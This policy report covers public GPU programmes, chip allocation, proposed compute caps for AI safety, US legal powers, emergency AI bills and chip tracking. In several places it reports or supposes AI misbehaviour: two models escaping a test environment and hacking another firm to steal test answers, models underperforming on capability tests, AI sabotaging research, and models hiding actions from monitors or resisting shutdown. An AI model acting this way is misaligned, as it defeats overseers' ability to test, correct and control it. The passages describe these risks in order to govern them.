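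The purchase ban that the lawmakers proposed covers data centres and government systems and does not mention phones, laptops or televisions, although they were plainly unhappy about Apple. Commerce could therefore compromise by allowing Chinese memory in consumer devices alone. Makers of those devices would then need less memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which could supply buyers with stricter security needs instead. The military objection would remain, because CXMT would earn the same money whether its chips went into a phone or a server.

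## Public computing centres, subsidies and state-directed supply

A government that wants to give a particular university or start-up access to AI chips usually buys or rents them like any other customer, places them in a data centre and decides who may use them over the internet. Export licensing can block a sale but can't provide this access. The government can choose users by expert review, serve them in order of arrival, or charge a subsidised price. Some programmes award a number of chips for a fixed period, while others award GPU hours. One GPU hour is the use of one chip for one hour, so 8,760 GPU hours keep a chip busy for a year.

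### One application in South Korea

South Korea spent about 1.46 trillion won in 2025 on more than 13,000 advanced GPUs, which three private cloud companies run on its behalf. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs* describes the first call for applications, which opened that December and offered 2,296 of Nvidia's H200s and 2,040 of its newer B200s.

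A university team that wanted 64 H200s for a year to build a medical model would be requesting eight servers, within the allowed range of two to 32. Expert reviewers would judge the project's technological and social impact, its contribution to the wider AI industry, and the team's readiness to carry it out. They would also interview the team, as interviews were required for requests of 64 H200s or more. If selected, the team would use the servers free of charge.

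A start-up with the same request would pay 5–10% of the market price, and a company run by young people would pay half that. At an illustrative rent of $3 per GPU hour, 64 chips would cost $1.7 million for the year on the open market. Through the programme, they would cost a start-up $84,000–168,000 and a company run by young people as little as $42,000.

The ministry received 514 applications for 13,712 GPUs and chose 159, covering 4,224 GPUs, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday. That is about 31% of both the applications and the GPUs requested. The average request and the average award were both around 27 GPUs, which suggests that reviewers gave successful applicants roughly what they asked for. Universities received 62% of the GPUs awarded.

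Under the ministry's plan for 2027, a project that uses less than 20% of its capacity for two months in a row must explain the low use to a review panel, and the ministry may take back the GPUs (이, 2026, *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*).

### Five programmes and one private campus

| Programme | Hardware | Price to users | How officials choose users |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's public GPUs | 10,104 GPUs in use by projects in September 2026 | free for universities and institutes, 5–10% of market price for companies | expert review |
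| IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 GPUs in private data centres | subsidised hourly rate | approval of each project |
| UK AI Research Resource | Dawn (1,024 GPUs) and the larger Isambard-AI | free | review, with separate routes by size |
| EU AI factories | 19 centres | free for small AI companies, while larger ones pay | queue for small requests, review for large ones |
| US NAIRR | 3.77 exaFLOPS pooled from many providers | free | review of a three-page proposal |

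Private cloud companies in India offer AI chips at rates set by tender, and the government pays part of the bill instead of buying the chips itself. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) gives a price of around 65 rupees per GPU hour, a rate that fits basic chips better than those used to train large models. Citing the official tender table, veda.ng lists the lowest bids as 153 rupees for an H100 and 323 for a B200. Of the 190 approved projects, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and other small companies. India's Press Information Bureau reports much stiffer competition in a related scheme, which selected 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals.

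The UK has separate application routes for large and small users. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists a general route for up to 10,000 GPU hours, one for small companies for up to 20,000, and one for projects that need 50,000 to 1.4 million. The largest award would keep about 160 chips running for a year. An earlier call from UKRI, the national research funder, offered 2 million GPU hours in awards of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. Winners receive machine time but no money, so they have to fund salaries themselves.

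The EU uses a queue for small requests. In its *AI Factories Access Calls*, EuroHPC JU promises newcomers access within two working days, in order of application. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, has a target of four working days for requests of up to 50,000 GPU hours from more experienced users. Larger projects wait for a cut-off date and a review. A queue is quick and leaves officials little room to favour anyone. It ignores merit, but that matters less when each user takes a small share of the machine.

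In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing resources in its first two and a half years, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. If the programme's 3.77 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the capacity of about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly four for each team or educator.

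These public programmes are tiny next to private investment. The Korean chips add up to about 20,000 H100-equivalents. The first phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus should have about 170 times the power those H100s would need, and newer chips do more work with the same power. Even within South Korea, the internet company Naver has announced plans for 60,000 GPUs. Public programmes on this scale can help a university study AI models or train small ones, but they cannot equip it to compete with the leading developers.

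Governments plan to expand public computing capacity. The UK government has committed £1 billion to expanding its capacity twentyfold in five years, and EuroHPC JU opened a call for much larger "gigafactories" in July 2026. South Korea aims to have 50,000 public GPUs by 2028. But private developers are expanding too, so the gap between public and private capacity may not narrow.

### How busy the chips are

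South Korea publishes unusually good data on what happens after the award, mostly because members of parliament keep asking for it. Average use of the government's own GPUs rose from 26.8% in March 2026 to 51.5% in September, according to *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026).

Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* gives almost the same figure for September, 51.8%, but its headline is misleading. The ministry says it has assigned practically all the chips it owns. The figure seems to measure how heavily users run the chips assigned to them. A team preparing data or checking results may leave its chips idle one week and still need them the next.

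Whether 51.5% is low depends on the comparison. The ministry says that even experienced users reach only 50–60%, though it has an obvious interest in setting a low standard. *“기업 GPU 활용률 5% 불과”* (박, 2026) reports that Cast AI found average GPU use of 5% across about 23,000 clusters on the three largest clouds. Cast AI sells services that help customers use cloud computers more efficiently, so its figure also deserves suspicion. The big AI developers presumably achieve much higher use than either figure, since idle chips cost them so much money. Still, the Korean record does not show that public chips are used less than those of ordinary companies.

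A separate Korean scheme, which rents GPUs from cloud companies and passes them on, looks worse. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reports that 350 of the 478 GPUs the scheme assigned in 2026 (73%) ran at less than 50% of capacity, a slightly higher share than the year before. The ministry has not explained how it calculates these rates.

A shortage of skilled staff may be part of the cause. Splitting one training run across dozens of chips takes expertise that many small companies and university labs lack. In a 2023 government-backed survey of 2,354 Korean AI companies, respondents rated the shortage of AI staff as a bigger obstacle (4.25 out of 5) than the shortage of computing (3.62). A programme might get more research from the same budget by buying fewer chips and hiring engineers to help its users.

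In India, the bottleneck seems to come earlier, when chips are assigned to users. veda.ng relays an Economic Times report that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, officials had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. More than 60% of the chips had no assigned user. If those figures are right, faster approvals or lower prices would help India more than buying additional chips.

South Korea's threshold for reclaiming chips is too low to recover much. A team that uses 21% of the capacity of its 128 B200s keeps all of them, although the equivalent of about 100 chips sits idle. A team near the limit could also run pointless jobs to stay above it. Awarding hours on a shared machine avoids some of this waste, because another user's job can start when a chip becomes idle, but a team may have to wait when it most needs the chips.

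### Picking winners

Sastry and colleagues warn that officials who steer research through compute can favour well-connected applicants or misjudge which projects will succeed. South Korea's contest to build a national AI model is the best test of these risks so far, because the state is choosing a few companies for large awards.

In August 2026 the government chose teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage for the next round. Each will receive GPU time worth about 40 billion won over six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). The government eliminated Motif Technologies, a small company that officials praised for world-class technology but marked down for usability.

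The contest's published weights were 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' ratings. The four teams finished close together, with only 2.4 points between first and last in the expert scores, and a different team led each category. Officials refused to publish individual scores, saying that small differences might unfairly hurt a company. Outsiders therefore cannot check the decision, but a losing team could lodge an objection, which is more recourse than Nvidia offers a customer it turns away.

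SK Telecom, which has announced plans for 50,000 GPUs of its own, is hardly priced out of the market, though there is no evidence of improper favouritism in the result. The contest also left 2,232 of the chips set aside for its teams unused until August, when the ministry allocated them to companies, universities and research institutes. Smaller applicants could have used them months earlier.

Programmes differ in how much they disclose. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* is a public register with columns for each applicant's name, the number and type of GPUs, the subsidy and the deadline for starting to use the GPUs. The total subsidy listed is about 13.3 billion rupees. *정부, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 할인 기준·공공성 확보 장치 '비공개'* (김, 2026) reports that South Korea's government declined to disclose the discount rules and public-interest safeguards for its planned National AI Computing Centre, prompting complaints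 in parliament. A consortium that includes Samsung's IT services company is building the centre and plans to open it at the end of 2028.

### Buying during a shortage

Supporters like public purchase because it forces no seller to do anything, but this also means the government has to wait for delivery like everyone else. In June 2026 South Korea agreed to pay three companies about 2.08 trillion won for another 9,704 GPUs, and it paid half in advance the following month. 한 reports that only 2,608 had arrived by 8 October and that one of the three companies had received none.

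The price per GPU also nearly doubled, from roughly 110 million won in the 2025 purchase to about 214 million in the 2026 one. The newer chips are considerably faster, which could explain much of the increase, and the two contracts may also cover different services.

Every chip the government buys is unavailable to other customers, and so is the memory inside it. If all 9,704 chips carry as much HBM as a B300, the wafers used for that memory could have supplied about 520,000 laptops with 16 GB each, which is 0.2% of the PCs that IDC expects manufacturers to ship in 2026. Amazon's order for 2 million GPUs is about 200 times the size of the government's purchase. At present, public buying makes the shortage worse by an amount too small to notice. The objection that it takes supply from other customers would be stronger if governments began to buy hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

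Delay is a bigger problem than price. For the chips South Korea bought in 2025, during a shortage, about six months passed between contract and allocation, and users took another five to reach 50% use. Officials could shorten the delay by choosing projects before the hardware arrives, but in October the ministry had not yet drawn up its allocation plan for 2027.

### China steers its own factories

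According to a Wall Street Journal article on Magzter, chip shortages in China became so acute that the government began intervening in how Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, distributes its output. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that officials were trying to give priority to Huawei, whose AI chips SMIC makes.

TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* and Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* repeat the claim, but both rely on the Journal, so the evidence comes only from one newspaper's anonymous sources. The account is plausible, since the state has great influence over SMIC, and Huawei is central to the state's plans, but it does not show how much capacity officials moved or which customers lost it.

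If the account is right, the arrangement works much like a priority-rated order. SMIC cannot quickly increase its output of advanced chips, so each wafer for Huawei means one fewer for other Chinese chip designers. Huawei or officials then decide which customers get the finished chips. An AI developer's access therefore depends on how both wafers and finished chips are allocated, and a rival chip designer may have to compete with Huawei for customers after losing factory capacity to it.

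Beijing probably made the shortage worse. TrendForce says the government had reportedly ordered state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Such an order shifts demand from Nvidia, whose chips are made in large factories in Taiwan, to the few Chinese production lines that can make advanced chips. The Journal's sources said DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had to delay a model because it lacked chips.

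Central and local officials are also pressing China's main chipmakers to expand production, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which carries reporting by Nikkei Asia. Hua Hong, the second-largest contract manufacturer, previously made older types of chip and has now joined the effort. Giving Huawei priority does not ease the main constraint, which a person with direct knowledge of the matter said was still the quality and quantity of what the factories produce.

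### Permission to import

The evidence that Beijing controls imports is firmer. James reports that Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and to Tencent in August 2026, using import licences that it grants case by case. Buyers need these licences as well as American approval.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a mainland university tender in October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each. It also reports a mainland quote for an eight-chip server at about three times the price a year earlier. These are single prices from a thin market, but they are consistent with a shortage caused by buyers being unable to import the stock waiting in Hong Kong.

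Import permits become valuable under such a system, because a company with a permit can buy chips at Nvidia's price while its competitors pay the higher mainland price. The difference on each chip is a scarcity rent that officials in effect hand out. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to lobby for permits, and officials can use them to reward their friends. An auction would send the rent to the treasury instead, but it would favour the richest companies, and the state would give up control over who gets the chips.

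Import limits may serve Beijing's longer-term aim of replacing Nvidia, since they guarantee customers for Huawei. For now, AI developers face higher prices and delayed models, and the domestic supply may or may not become good enough.

### Vouchers for computing time

Some Chinese cities, including Shanghai, also give small companies computing vouchers, which pay part of the bill at an approved data centre. The company chooses what to run, and officials do not have to assign machines. A city can also create demand for domestic chips by accepting vouchers only at data centres that use them.

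Vouchers work best when data centres have spare capacity, because a subsidy can then put idle chips to use. If a centre already has paying customers for all its chips, vouchers raise prices without adding supply, as would the tax credits that SEMI suggested for electronics buyers. Buying more chips would at least enlarge a country's own supply, if it could get them delivered.

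## Limits on computing power proposed for AI safety

Public computing programmes give more people access to AI chips, but some people who work on AI safety want rules that limit how much compute goes into making AI more powerful. They fear that AI systems will soon do most of the research that improves AI, and that each generation will then build the next faster than people can test or control it. This research needs chips to run those systems, test their ideas and train the next model, so compute is an obvious thing to limit.

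### What AI company employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

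The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not mention chips or quotas. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the statement's timing to a security breach at OpenAI. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test answers.

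The signatories disagree about what should come next, as shown by their comments collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the writer Zvi. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies to coordinate a slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether one will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI employee signed the letter but opposes any stop.

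Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company gives up little by asking for tools, so these endorsements are weak evidence that either company would accept a cap. The signatures also don't show what most employees think. According to a count that Zvi relays, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, though they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

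### Dividing one company's compute

About a week later, a group of AI forecasters published a more specific plan, which they called tentative. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to run existing models for customers. (Running a finished model is called inference.)

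The second option would let each company keep using up to 5% of its compute to make models more capable. At least 70% would have to go to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research.

Suppose that a fictional company, Larkspur AI, has the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips and now spends more than half of its compute on new models:

| Use of compute | Now, in H100-equivalents | Under the minimums |
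|---|---|---|
| Inference for customers | 80,000 | 140,000 |
| Safety research | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| More capable models | 110,000 | 10,000 |

Larkspur's compute for new models would fall by a factor of 11. The effective cut would be smaller, because some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this benefit would be equivalent to another 5% of the company's compute. Larkspur would then have the equivalent of about 20,000 chips for new models, between a fifth and a sixth of what it uses for them now.

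Company staff and regulators would argue about which experiments count as safety research. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies publish the results and nearly all the code from experiments run on the computing power reserved for safety. If a company used that computing power to improve its products, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefit. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The required share would start at about 5% and rise once officials had learned which exceptions to allow.

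The inference share has loopholes too. A friendly company could, as a customer, use Larkspur's model to generate training data and sell the data back to Larkspur. The plan would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. Outside auditors would check compliance with the same access to company systems that employees have. The evaluation group METR already has this access at Anthropic.

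Officials would adjust the minimums based on tests of how capable the companies' models were, including unreleased ones. Small adjustments would have large effects. If capabilities rose too fast and officials raised the inference minimum from 70% to 72.5%, Larkspur's remaining 10,000 chips would become 5,000. This would give companies a strong reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether their scores jumped.

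The rule also limits only the share of a company's chips that can be used for new models, not the number. If Larkspur bought another 200,000 chips, it could use 20,000 for new models instead of 10,000. The rule would not reduce demand for chips or memory, so it would not help phone makers. It might increase demand, because a company that wanted to do more research would have to buy 20 chips for each one it could use for that research.

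The third option, an alternative to the minimums, would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If Larkspur finished a model in January, it could sell it at once but could not use it to help build the next one until October. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. Companies would also lose little if automated research turned out to be less powerful than its supporters expect. However, auditors would need to examine what the models were doing and decide which tasks counted as AI research.

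The last option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. That maximum is very high, since three companies at that level for 18 months would have a combined risk of about 42%. In its example, the AI Futures Project accepts a risk this large because it expects a full-speed race to be much worse and assumes that the United States must stay ahead of China.

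The group considers limits on risk the best option if officials carry them out well, because such limits would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. But assessors would have to rely on judgement, and a government could use that to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder, but they apply equally to every company, and corruption would be easier to spot.

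### A treaty limit on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that human extinction could result from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto decisions.

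The main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | no oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | advance report, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10²⁴ | banned |
| More than 10²³, when retraining a model that predates the treaty | banned |

Leading models already exceeded the upper limit when Scher and colleagues wrote. They estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models, and officials could permit training runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

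The treaty is far stricter than the compute shares. At 40% of their top speed, Larkspur's last 10,000 chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. In three months, they could train a model using 30 times that many operations.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a declared site, so that the training limit could be enforced. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used and could require owners to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check adequately.

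Governments would also monitor the production of AI chips and HBM, and could cap the number of AI chips made in a year. A cap is the measure most likely to affect consumer electronics. At the 3-to-1 trade ratio, making a million fewer B300s would free enough wafers for the memory in 54 million laptops. But countries outside the treaty could lose out, because selling them any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better would require authorisation. This rule would cover the processors in modern phones, and probably their DRAM.

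### Gaming PCs and small laboratories

Scher and colleagues set the exemption at 16 H100s because few individuals own that many. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level.

An ordinary gaming PC is far below the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's, so it would take 48 of them to exceed the exemption. But the draft counts chips that are merely in the same place, and it includes hardware that people could adapt for AI. Read literally, it would cover a large gaming café or a shop's warehouse full of graphics cards. This is presumably unintended, and a final text would need to exclude them.

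Small laboratories are closer to the limit because the draft also counts a cluster's memory. The exemption ends at 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB and would be exempt, but five B300s would exceed the limit, and a server with eight has 2,304 GB. As chips carry more memory, the exemption will cover fewer of them.

A university team that rents its chips would mainly be restricted in what it could train. Even the smallest award of H200s in South Korea's public programme, 16 chips, would exceed the memory limit. Those chips are already in commercial data centres, which would become declared sites, and the team could keep using them remotely. But any training run above 10²² operations would need approval from two foreign governments, and the team would have to give inspectors its code and access to its data.

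### Cheaper algorithms, foreign rivals and old chips

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would, in a little over four years, take 10²². A small laboratory could then train it in a week on exempt chips without telling anyone.

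Lowering the limits to keep pace with better training methods would soon affect ordinary people. After three years, the exemption would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one, which is less computing power than two RTX 4090 cards provide. Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers and doubt that they could. They propose instead that governments ban research on better training methods and enforce the ban with interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

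The objection is strong, and most of it is conceded in the reply, since hardware limits would work for long only if governments also limited what scientists may study. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips. Hardware limits could also fail suddenly. By the same 2024 estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. The AI Futures Project's plan is less vulnerable to this problem because officials would tighten its limits as measured capabilities rose, and because it is meant to gain only limited time.

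A limit in one country might let its rivals catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months in mid-2026, but argues that China would need about a year to close it if the United States stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so they would slow down too. The United States could also speed up again if China came close.

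That reply supports a short national pause but not a long one. It also assumes that a government would notice in time that it was losing its lead, and that companies could restart quickly. Only an international agreement could allow a pause of more than about a year, and in late 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no political will for the one they proposed.

A rule that controls only new chips, such as a cap on production, would leave millions of AI chips in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Both plans cover chips that companies already own, but neither would remove them. The AI Futures Project warns that chips could pile up during a long international pause, and that AI might then advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

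Finally, quotas tend to favour established companies. Under the 70% rule, a start-up with 20,000 chips would have to find customers for 14,000 of them before it had a product to sell. The government could exempt companies with fewer than 10,000 chips, the same number Larkspur could use for new models. But Larkspur might then pay ten exempt start-ups to do its research, so officials would have to check who was funding whom. The treaty would favour established companies even more, because owners of the most powerful models could keep selling them while the ban on large training runs would stop anyone from building a competitor.

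### Preparing without a cap

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also thinks the risks of automated AI research justify action now, but it does not recommend a general limit on compute. It considers the term "pacing" too vague and warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. Evidence on whether AI research is already speeding up is mixed. In Anthropic's own tests, its latest models appear to have improved faster than the earlier trend, but as of August 2026 the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration.

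IFP would have researchers first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or doing safety research. This resembles the AI Futures Project's compute shares, but IFP would use incentives, target only the most dangerous work and act only after that point. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on this rule, because those who expect slow progress would not expect it to apply.

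Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparatory. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year; publishing information about how much research AI systems do; and building a data centre whose use outsiders could verify. IFP also wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead and give the government more time.

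These measures would be useful even if the danger proved small, so they are easier to defend than a cap. IFP also wants the government to make it easier to build and power data centres. That would help customers and the economy, but it would also increase the compute that companies could switch to automated research before officials had agreed on a threshold. The approach depends on setting the threshold in time, and IFP asks how long policymakers would have.

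### What a president could do alone

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a pause today with little preparation, though it accepts that some measures might need approval from Congress. This is legally doubtful. A president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and no statute clearly allows a general limit on how much computing a company does in the United States. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power.

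The most obvious candidate for a legal basis for such limits in the US is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which underlies most US sanctions. It lets a president who has declared an emergency block or regulate the "use" of property. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs, mainly because the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

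The ruling does not rule out a limit on compute, because such a limit is not a tax. The Act's wording fits a ban on using property better than a tariff. But three of the six justices in the majority also wanted clear permission from Congress before a president makes a decision of such economic importance. They would probably be sceptical of a cap on the whole AI industry.

The Act's conditions are a bigger obstacle. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest. A president could probably restrict a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. Limits on an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Ohio would be much harder to justify when the danger comes from the model itself. The president could point to foreign theft of American models, but that is a better argument for security rules than for a cap.

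The Defense Production Act might reach further, but limiting AI research would be an odd use of a law meant to secure defence supplies. Export controls have already had some effect inside the United States. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with them, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government therefore has power over who may use a model, even without a law on AI safety, but this does not let it limit how much compute a company uses for research.

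Congress could almost certainly pass a cap under its power to regulate commerce between states, but companies would still have constitutional objections, including one under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, Larkspur's chips would cost roughly $6 billion. A limit on training would probably not count as a taking, because the company could still earn money from customers. An order to switch the chips off would give the company a much stronger claim.

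A limit on compute raises less of a free-speech problem than a limit on research. US appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but a rule that counts operations applies regardless of what the code expresses. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on certain research would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge. The AI Futures Project's proposed requirement to publish safety work would be too, because it would compel companies to speak and perhaps to reveal trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treats as property.

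Checking compliance would raise further disputes. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would inspect the chips and how the inspectors would protect the information they collected. They suggest collecting only what inspectors need, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. The MIRI treaty would require much more information than that about medium-sized runs.

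### Bills for emergency suspension

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would give the government clearer powers, but only in emergencies, and neither would set a general limit on compute.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the treaty limit. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new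 finding. A company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the other bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require companies to be able to shut down models whose computing would cost more than $100 million, if the company earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor or resisting a shutdown. Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day.

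Lieu's bill comes closer to rationing in one respect, because officials writing its rules would have to consider graduated measures, including reducing the compute allocated to a model. But the bill does not mention training, sets no time limit on orders and allows them only after an incident. Trahan's bill would let officials act before an incident and stop training. Under either bill, an order would apply to particular models, so a company could use the freed chips for another model.

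Trahan's bill would also make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a later president could not use emergency economic powers to do this. Congress would need to reconcile the bill with Lieu's if it wanted both.

Neither bill has good prospects in this Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Trahan's bill as awaiting action by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus among lawmakers and President Trump's continued opposition to regulation. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a bill that would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet department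 to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

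## Tracking chips and verifying their use

Officials can enforce a hardware rule only if they can find out whether companies obey it. What they need to know depends on the rule:

| Fact to check | Rules that depend on it | Who knows it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many wafers a factory gives each product | reserved shares of memory, production caps | a few manufacturers | over months |
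| Who owns a chip | export licences, caps on one developer's compute | thousands of buyers and resellers | with each sale |
| Where a chip is | export controls, a treaty's declared sites | the data centre's operator | within days |
| What a chip computes | training limits, minimum shares for inference or safety research | the operator, or only its customer | within seconds |

A chip's manufacture is easier to verify than its owner or location, and its use is the hardest to verify. A wafer spends months in a factory where hundreds of machines log its progress, so a false record would have to match many others. A chip can change owner or country in a few days. A chip used to train a banned model looks the same afterward as one used to answer customers' questions.

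### Auditing memory

Auditors would begin by asking a memory manufacturer how many wafers it starts each month for each product. HBM and ordinary DRAM have different circuit layouts, so the factory has to know which one a wafer is for when it starts making it. The auditors would then compare the number of wafers with the number of chips sold or in stock. Suppose a DDR5 wafer yields 900 good chips and the company reports 10,000 wafers, which should produce 9 million chips. If its sales and unsold stock total 8 million, it must explain what happened to the output of about 1,100 wafers.

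A dishonest company could sell some chips secretly and report them as faulty. This would be easier to hide with HBM than with DDR5, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Auditors could compare the failure rate with earlier months and with the other manufacturers' rates, or count the rejects before the factory destroys them. There are only three large companies to check, so this is manageable if South Korea agrees to it.

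Tracking memory chips after they are sold is much harder. The PCs that IDC expects companies to ship in 2026 would need about 2 billion DDR5 chips if each had 16 GB. Many chips pass through distributors and module makers such as Team Group. A chip's markings identify its manufacturer and production batch, but not whether it will end up in a laptop or a server. Even the low-power memory used in phones can't be treated as a separate category, because Nvidia uses the same type in its AI servers.

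A rule that reserved memory for consumer goods would therefore need a second check, on the device makers. A company that bought 160 million GB of reserved memory should be able to show sales of about 10 million laptops with 16 GB each. If it had sold only 7 million, officials would ask about the other 48 million GB. The check could work for the largest phone and PC makers, though some, such as Dell, also make servers and could put the reserved memory in those. It would probably fail among small buyers, who could resell their reserved memory to a cloud company at a profit.

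AI chips are easier to track because there are millions of them rather than billions, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and most are used in large data centers. Nearly all research on hardware tracking concerns these chips, so it offers little help to a government that wants to protect phone makers.

### A registry of AI chips

A registry would start with chip designers such as Nvidia, which would tell officials each chip's serial number and first buyer. Every later owner would report when it sold, moved or scrapped a chip. Officials would then have a list of who should hold which chips and could add up each company's total to enforce a cap.

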